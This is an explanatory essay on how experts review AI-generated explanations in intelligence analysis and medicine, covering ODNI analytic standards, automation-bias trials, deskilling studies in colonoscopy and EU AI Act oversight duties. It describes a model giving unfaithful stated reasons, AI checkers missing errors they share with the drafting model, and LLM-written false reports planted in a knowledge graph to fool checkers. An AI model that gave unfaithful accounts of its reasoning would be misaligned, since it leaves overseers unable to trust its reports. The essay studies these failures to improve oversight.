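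Faithfulness matters less when people can inspect the evidence themselves. The similarity to earlier autumns is a reason to expect an exercise whether or not it influenced the model, just as a proof is valid however the mathematician found it. Faithfulness does matter when the model's ranking is used as evidence, as when a report cites agreement between analyst and model. It also matters for predicting what the model will do with the next convoy, whose folder may have a different name. A model can also faithfully report a bad reason, so passing this test does not replace comparing the hypotheses.

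### Contributions and past accuracy

The checker compares the assessment with the analyst's first note and the model's first output to find out who contributed what. A provenance record should link all three. The model was given the note before it answered, so the two judgements were not independent. The analyst had written 60 per cent, and the 85 per cent came from the model. The sentence about the field hospital also came from the model, and no one had looked for a hospital in the images. A minister who saw only the analyst's name on the report would probably assume that someone had looked for one.

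No single outcome can show whether 85 per cent was the right figure. The service has to collect earlier assessments with a similar probability and count how many proved correct. Suppose it finds 40 with clear outcomes, and 26 of them (65 per cent) were right. If the true rate were 85 per cent, chance would produce a result this low less than 1 per cent of the time. If it found only ten such assessments and seven were right, the shortfall would be weak evidence that 85 per cent was too high, because chance would produce seven or fewer about 18 per cent of the time.

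The record also has to come from comparable cases. A new version of the model can make the record obsolete, and convoys whose purpose became clear may have been easier to judge than those whose purpose remained unknown.

### Reference diagnoses in medicine

Medical researchers can more often compare a conclusion with a reference diagnosis, the best available answer to what was wrong with the patient. Sometimes it comes from a definitive test, such as a biopsy for a suspected melanoma. If there is no such test, they ask a panel of experts, as Agarwal and colleagues did for chest X-rays, or follow the patients to see what happens.

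Each method of checking has its own errors. Suppose a model and a panel are each right about a yes-or-no diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases, with independent errors. They will agree in 82 per cent of cases, so if the model is scored against the panel, it will seem less accurate than it is. Even a perfect model would score only 90 per cent. If the panel members have read the model's draft, their errors are no longer independent of the model's, and the model may seem more accurate than it is.

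A definitive test can also mislead if only some patients get it. Suppose 20 of 200 breathless patients have a lung clot, and a model flags 30 patients, 15 of them correctly. If the hospital scans only those 30, its records will show 15 clots found and none missed. The other five patients with clots will have gone home, and the hospital can find them only by following up the patients it didn't scan.

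A panel also needs enough information about the patient, because physicians who read only the records may judge too favourably, as the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues suggests. Reviewers can use a reference diagnosis to check only the conclusion, so a team that correctly names heart failure but overlooks the missed tablets would pass. They therefore have to grade the reasons separately, as reviewers did in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

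### American standards for intelligence analysis

Intelligence services rarely have a reference answer, so they also judge how an analyst reached and presented a conclusion. The American rules for this grew out of failures such as the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, which contained unexplained statements of confidence, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University. A 2004 law then required evaluations of whether reports properly express uncertainty, and a 2007 directive turned this requirement into standards for analysts.

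The current version is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe how good and credible their sources are, including possible deception. They must separate information from assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternative hypotheses. They must state probabilities in fixed terms, using either this set or an equivalent one.

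| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the convoy assessment, "very likely" was the correct term for 85 per cent. Including the fuel trucks lowers the figure to just under 55 per cent, so the correct term is "roughly even chance".

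ODNI separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and logic behind the estimate. An analyst may have high confidence that an event has a roughly even chance of happening, but must not state the confidence level and the likelihood in the same sentence.

Analysts must also state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The convoy assessment depends on the adversary not copying its own autumn routine, but this assumption is not stated in the text. The assessment should also include indicators that would change the judgement, such as the arrival of a field hospital.

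The analytic standards cover sources, rival hypotheses and how analysts express confidence. They do not require anyone to test whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer, or to separate the model's contribution from the analyst's. A newer directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), partly addresses the division of work. Personnel remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must also be able to trace data from a system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

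Federal News Network reported that a separate standard from December 2024 covers the citation of public and commercial information, including services that use AI. According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source and requires analysts to give enough detail for readers to judge what the tool contributed. For an LLM, the model version, prompt and settings can all affect the output. If the report records these details and preserves the inputs, a checker can rerun the model and test its faithfulness, at least while that version remains available. The Cipher Brief's contributor considers the AI directive only a partial answer and wants the general analytic standards to cover a model's data inputs, its prompts and the reasons for choosing it.

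McMahon asked what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards, those on assumptions and alternatives. The tool would have to cite documents that the analyst can open and mark exact quotations. It would also have to keep its assumptions consistent while updating them for new information. For example, if a later report showed that someone else had been driving the car, the tool would have to withdraw its claim about the suspect. For each alternative hypothesis, it would have to explain why the evidence for it was weaker.

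McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to do this, but presents no test. A current LLM can easily divide its text into information, assumptions and judgements on request. The labels could still be unfaithful, because a model can list an assumption that didn't affect its answer and omit the folder name that did.

McMahon also proposes adding a rule that analysts using generative AI must rely on their own independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an analyst who has read a model's draft can learn its argument and explain it fluently without forming an independent judgement. A note the analyst wrote before opening the draft would be better evidence of independent judgement than a fluent explanation.

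### Telling decision-makers that AI contributed

The American AI directive requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. ODNI allows exceptions for security, operations and the protection of sources. The directive's policy rules do not define "substantially". They also largely exempt unmodified AI tools that the public can use for free on the same terms.

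*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government. The researchers interviewed analysts and officials and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a fictitious AI system's findings about a threat to an election.

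The officials questioned the AI's findings far more than they normally question other intelligence. They trusted it more to identify events than to determine causes. This is a problem for joint explanations, because the purpose of the convoy matters more than its size. They also wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, leaving others out of parts of it. One participant, who knew little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

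Hughes and colleagues recommend disclosure in layers. The main report should make sense to a reader without technical knowledge, and details of the system's performance and limits should be available on request. Participants generally agreed that most reports need only state that AI played a part. Even that could distract readers if its role was minor. Too much detail about a tool might also lead readers to give the tool extra weight.

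Analysts would reduce several technical measures to the model's accuracy and past consistency, then combine these into one rating, which would help determine the wording of the final judgement. A single rating suits a busy minister, but a model that does well on average can still be unreliable on the case at hand. The rating for the convoy could be high even though the model had relied on the folder name.

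The exercise showed what officials asked for, but it could not show which form of disclosure led to better decisions, because everyone saw AI-based findings and there was no comparison group. One workable test for when to disclose the AI's influence would be to remove its contribution and estimate the probability again. If the probability term for any major hypothesis changes, say from "unlikely" to "likely", the AI has substantially influenced the judgement, and the reader should know.

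### How well people catch errors

All these rules assume that a person reviewing an explanation will notice what is wrong with it. Palmieri and colleagues call human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI for open-source intelligence. None of the papers they reviewed on agents (systems that plan and use tools by themselves) tested whether oversight worked. One paper proposed checkpoints at which analysts would review an agent's output, but did not measure how many errors the analysts caught.

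The direct evidence they cite is a small study in which researchers used a language model to write false reports about cyberattacks, with errors about the method, the product or the attacker. The researchers mixed these with real reports and asked ten cybersecurity professionals to tell them apart. According to The CyberWire's *Misinformation risk and the security community*, a first-person account of the study, the participants had five to thirty years of experience. They rated 78.5 per cent of the false reports as true and judged only 36.8 per cent of all the reports correctly.

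Palmieri and colleagues add that participants were equally likely to accept false and real reports. In that case, a reviewer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no information about whether a report is real. If 9 per cent of incoming reports were false, 9 per cent of approved reports would also be false. However, the published figures are consistent with each other only if nearly three-quarters of the reports were false, or if "equally likely" is only approximate.

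Ten people are too few to estimate a general rate of detection. The study also tested false evidence, not faulty reasoning in a joint explanation. Analysts could not have detected the deception by opening the cited reports, because the reports themselves were false. They would have needed independent information, such as the affected company's own records. The result is therefore more relevant to deliberate deception than to ordinary citation errors, which a careful reader can find.

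Experts catch some of a model's errors, but far from all, as did the radiologists studied by Senoner and colleagues. Users can also check a model's output less closely over time, as SmartBook's users did.

A hospital or intelligence service can measure its own reviewers by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many they find. It can also have two people review the same drafts separately. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is

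$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The two reviewers have together found 16 of an estimated 20 errors, so about four remain. The estimate uses a method developed for counting wild animals, which assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Subtle errors break that assumption because both reviewers tend to miss them, so the true number remaining is probably higher. Both are especially likely to miss a hypothesis that the explanation leaves out.

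### Using a model as the checker

An AI checker can read every citation in a report without tiring. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) used GPT-4o to score the accuracy, clarity and other qualities of passages about who was behind a cyberattack and how it had happened. Passages from the study's own research agent scored higher than those from ordinary LLMs. With o3-mini, the agent's average scores for explaining an attack's cause often exceeded 4.5.

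Scores like these can be a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. A model can judge clarity from the text alone, but it needs the evidence to judge accuracy. AI judges can also favour text written with help from a similar model, which may explain why GPT-4.1 rated the notes in the Kenyan study by Korom and colleagues higher than physicians did.

Checking against outside information is more promising. Palmieri and colleagues describe Verify-and-Edit, a method that splits a model's reasoning into claims, looks each one up and revises those that fail. It improved accuracy on two sets of general-knowledge questions by 4.5 and 5.9 per cent compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The gains are modest, and an analyst can't look up the purpose of a convoy the way someone could look up the known answers to these questions.

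An AI checker adds less if it shares the misconceptions of the model that wrote the draft. Suppose a draft has 10 wrong claims and the checker catches 80 per cent of errors, leaving two. If five of the ten come from a misconception that both models share, the checker misses all five and catches four of the others, so six remain. A checker from a different developer may share fewer misconceptions, though models trained on much the same text will still have some in common. Giving the checker only the claim and the source also helps, because a persuasive argument in the draft then can't influence it.

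Planted evidence can fool a checker that looks up claims in a database. In the study of false cyberattack reports, the researchers also fed their fake reports into a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that a defence system had extracted from such reports. An AI checker that consulted this database would find the false claim there and mark it as confirmed.

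## Where the division of labour breaks down

In the usual arrangement, a model proposes an explanation and an expert judges it. This works if the expert can tell good output from bad, has time to do so, keeps the necessary skill, and has enough control over the result to answer for it. An expert corrects a model's error only by completing three steps:

$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{examined}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{examined}) \times P(\text{changed} \mid \text{noticed})$$

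To correct an AI's error, an expert has to check the output, recognise the error and override the AI. An expert who manages each step 80 per cent of the time corrects only 51 per cent of the errors. Lack of time mainly reduces the chance that the expert checks, loss of skill reduces the chance of recognising the error, and fear of blame can reduce the chance of overriding the AI.

### Following wrong advice

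*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether physicians with training in AI would catch a model's mistakes. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both. The researchers gave half the physicians recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

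| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The reasoning score covers the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the next steps, so the bad advice made the physicians' explanations worse as well as their answers. The preprint's 95 per cent confidence interval for the first difference runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

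These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were equally hard, the physicians given flawed advice still ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of the cases where the advice was flawed, so they resisted many of the errors.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is harm from the planted errors, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same three cases and no group worked without AI. If unaided physicians would have been right 62 per cent of the time, the errors only deprived physicians of good advice. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that they did not prevent the problem.

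### Overriding right advice

Experts also reject correct advice. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, gave a model's probabilities too little weight. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts.

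*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely using a tool that flags bleeding inside the skull. Half said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If they act on these answers, the tool can reassure them but will rarely correct a mistaken first impression.

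The radiologists had reason to distrust the tool. Only 18.5 per cent thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and a third said the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. When a condition is rare, even a good tool can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and a tool flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. It will raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones.

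Such an alert has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a radiologist reads a scan and puts the chance of a bleed at 1 per cent, an independent alert should raise it to about 8 per cent. Rejecting the alert would be right 11 times out of 12, but the scan still deserves a second look because a missed bleed can be fatal. The share of alerts that experts reject is therefore a poor measure of aversion, and recording whether they looked again would be better.

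When radiologists reject an AI's alert, hospitals may need years to find out whether the rejection was a mistake. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a safety-net alert drew radiologists' attention to suspicious breast X-rays. Radiologists who rejected an alert may have spared a healthy woman further tests or missed a cancer, and the researchers plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out which.

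*MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, notes that over-reliance and under-reliance on AI occur in the same clinical environment. Telling everyone to be more sceptical would therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### Too little time to check

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, studied a task much like checking passports. They asked 129 lay people whether two photographs, shown for two, five or ten seconds, were of the same person. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated face-recognition system's decision and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right in 92.3 per cent of cases.

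The system's help raised accuracy most when people had the least time. But people with its help were still less accurate on average than the system alone, and its wrong decisions made them less accurate at every time limit. Participants could not look at the photographs again after seeing the system's decision. An expert who reviews a summary without opening the evidence is in much the same position. The pattern was similar in an earlier version of the experiment but not statistically significant, perhaps because the task was too easy.

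*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found something similar in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Under time pressure, participants relied more on the AI, and its wrong advice seemed to do more damage. But the AI also appeared to offset some of the accuracy loss caused by hurrying.

AI may help doctors less as the working day goes on. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 49.9 per cent of patients who were among the first three of the day and in 39.9 per cent of later patients. Without it, the figures were 39.4 and 40.9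 per cent.

Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors tire of the alerts. Ordinary tiredness should also have lowered detection without the software, so their explanation is plausible. But they did not report how doctors responded to individual alerts, and doctors who see seven patients a day may differ from those who see three.

AI can also save experts' time, though often less than it first appears. Two radiologists normally read each X-ray in European breast screening. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculated the effect of replacing one of them with AI in Norway. This would halve the number of readings radiologists do but have only a low to moderate effect on their total workload, because a reading takes 30 to 60 seconds and screening is only part of their job.

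When AI replaces the second reader in breast screening, some of the time saved goes into settling disagreements. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a study in which the share of examinations sent to arbitration rose by 15 percentage points after this change. For every 1,000 women, radiologists would do 1,000 fewer readings but 150 more arbitrations. That saves time only if an arbitration takes less than 6.7 times as long as a reading, or roughly three to seven minutes. Employers may also fill the saved time with more scans. *Radiologist burnout* reports that radiologists' workload has risen sharply over two decades and that falling payments have increased the pressure to read more.

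The evidence from intelligence work is descriptive. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses LLMs to summarise large volumes of public information. It also describes cyber operations in which collection, analysis and decisions happen continuously instead of one after another. Nobody appears to have measured how these changes affect what analysts check.

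If a model writes more summaries but the analyst has no more time to check them, more errors are likely to get through. Suppose an analyst has two hours a day for checking and needs six minutes per summary, which is enough time to check 20. That covers 80 per cent of the summaries if the model writes 25 a day, but only 10 per cent if it writes 200. If 5 per cent of summaries contain an error, then even if the analyst catches every error in the summaries they check, the number that get through rises from an average of one every four days to nine a day.

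### Whether experts lose their skill

An expert who seldom works without AI may become worse at catching its mistakes. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

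The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

This before-and-after comparison shows that detection fell, but it cannot establish that AI was the cause, because no centre went without AI over the same period. Other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Detection also fell most at the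 centres that started with the highest rates, which can happen by chance alone when the starting figures were unusually high.

Results from days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on those days, also below the original 28.4 per cent, although chance could explain that gap. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, the software should have kept detection at least at its old level. If the gap is real, either something else lowered detection on all days, or doctors had begun to search less carefully even with the software on.

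Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took decades to acquire. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused when working without the AI. Such a lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They argue that doctors may shift their effort from spotting polyps (growths in the bowel, including adenomas) to other parts of the examination. This shift, they say, becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers stress that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they call for trials.

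*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whereas the Polish study counted patients with adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
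|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did clearly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss of skill.

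Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues installed the software in half of one centre's examination rooms for three years. Doctors there also worked both with and without it, but detection without it did not decline. However, three years of experience could have offset a loss, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that the team included developers of the software.

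The evidence is therefore mixed even for colonoscopy, and all of it concerns spotting things in an image. We can infer little from it about whether clinicians who read an LLM's differential diagnoses become worse at producing their own, or whether analysts who revise a model's drafts stop thinking of other hypotheses. Beginners may face a larger risk than experts, because someone who has never written an assessment without a model has no earlier skill to rely on.

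### Who answers for the result

Suppose a radiologist has only a minute to review a model's draft report on a breathless patient. The draft omits the patient's enlarged heart, the radiologist signs it, and the patient turns out to have heart failure. An investigator who knows the outcome and has an hour to study the image will easily see the enlarged heart. The report names the radiologist but not the developer who built the model or the manager who set the number of scans per hour.

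It is fair to blame people for a mistake only if they could have discovered it and done something about it. In the convoy assessment, the analyst could have found out how heavily the model relied on a folder name only by running it repeatedly with altered inputs. If the service gave the analyst neither the time nor the access to do this, the analyst is held responsible, by signing, for something beyond their control.

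Software logs can expose experts to blame whichever way they decide. A clinician who follows wrong advice can be accused of failing to supervise the model, and one who overrides correct advice can be accused of ignoring a recorded warning. Fear of blame may therefore lead clinicians to accept advice they doubt, or to redo all the model's work in case it is wrong, which saves no time.

Organisations generally assign responsibility to the expert, as the American AI directive for intelligence agencies does. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, says that critical decisions and risk assessments remain with people, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. Such rules make experts answerable for mistakes without giving them the means to prevent them. It would be fairer to ask whether competent colleagues with the same information and time would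 usually catch the error. If nine in ten would miss it, most of the fault lies with whoever set those conditions.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further and requires some of the means for human oversight. It counts AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

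These duties do not yet apply to diagnostic devices. The Act as passed set their start date at 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028. The Act also does not specify how much time adequate oversight takes. According to the Norwegian study of radiologists' workload, the procedures for overseeing AI still need to be defined, and defining them might eventually allow AI to read low-risk X-rays alone.

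Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The right applies to listed uses, including emergency triage but not most diagnostic devices, and the Act as passed set its start date as 2 August 2026. A hospital could probably comply without knowing why its model had ranked a patient as less urgent, since the Article does not require a faithful account of the model's reasoning. The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its rules do not protect intelligence analysts who use such systems.

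### The debate in the CIA's journal

Intelligence professionals disagree about how fast to adopt AI when these conditions are uncertain. A researcher at the National Intelligence University wrote the June 2026 *Studies in Intelligence* article that warned of a drift towards the most common interpretation. The article argues that earlier technology mostly changed the information analysts received, whereas generative AI takes part in the reasoning. A model that frames a problem and its possible answers can influence analysts before they have formed a judgement. Analysts then assess a machine's interpretation of the evidence instead of interpreting it themselves.

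The article argues that analysts are likely to give fluent text too much weight, especially when busy, and that junior analysts may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors through which they learn to judge. Its remedies include marking which parts came from AI, recording the prompts, using several models and investigating failures afterwards. The article offers a practitioner's arguments rather than measurements, though the experiments on time pressure support its point about busy analysts. One of its premises, that LLMs cannot generate new knowledge, is out of date.

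In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. If so, an analyst who relies on a model delegates a second time. Decision-makers, who already cannot check the analyst's sources, then also depend on model reasoning that the analyst cannot fully check.

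In the same journal, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen argue for moving faster. Their *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination with a system in which all three happen at once and adapt to each other. One of them is a retired CIA officer and the other two work on the agency's digital strategy. They acknowledge that their proposal depends on substantial advances in AI. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

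Supporters also argue that AI could make analysis easier to check. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a finished report usually leaves out the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. With AI tools, an analyst could record them in a searchable log.

The case for speed has some merit, because a warning about the convoy is useless once the column has crossed the border. The two sides could agree to keep logs, but they disagree about whether someone should review an assessment before it reaches its reader. If analysis and dissemination happen at the same time, a minister may act on the folder-name error before anyone has opened the file. A log would help the service find the error later, but it would not undo the minister's decision.

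### Remedies that researchers have tested

General training has the weakest record, since a 20-hour course was not enough for the physicians in the 2025 trial. Ongoing, specific feedback looks more promising. Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya resolved more red alerts after receiving coaching and comparisons with their peers, though a faster tool may also have contributed.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a way of directing physicians' attention, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating of the recommendation's accuracy with a red, amber or green light, based on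 the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the few remedies with a positive result from a randomised trial. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show which helped. The lights may also work less well outside the experiment, where more of the errors may come from misconceptions that the models share. A green light on a shared error could make physicians less careful than they would be without a light.

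Selective review saves experts' time by sending them only some cases, or by varying how closely they look. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software estimated each woman's risk, which determined how many radiologists read her X-ray. According to the review of screening strategies, this reduced readings by 44 per cent with almost no change in arbitration. In the nationwide screening study, radiologists spent less time on examinations the AI had labelled normal. That is sensible if the label is reliable, but any cancer the AI has missed will be in the images that get the least attention.

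Anyone who adopts selective review therefore also needs to examine a random sample of the cases that the model classifies as routine. If the model is wrong about 2 per cent of those cases, a sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. An intelligence service could do the same with its summaries. The sample would reveal citation errors and omissions, but probably not a convoy that an adversary had disguised as routine.

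Practising without AI is a popular proposal for preserving skill, but the colonoscopy studies did not test whether it works. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the software off and separately auditing performance with and without it. The separate audits would at least show a hospital whether its doctors were getting worse. But if the gain among Norway's inexperienced doctors is typical, turning the software off for 100 of a trainee's colonoscopies would leave about eight more patients with an undetected polyp. Practising on recorded cases instead would avoid this harm to patients.
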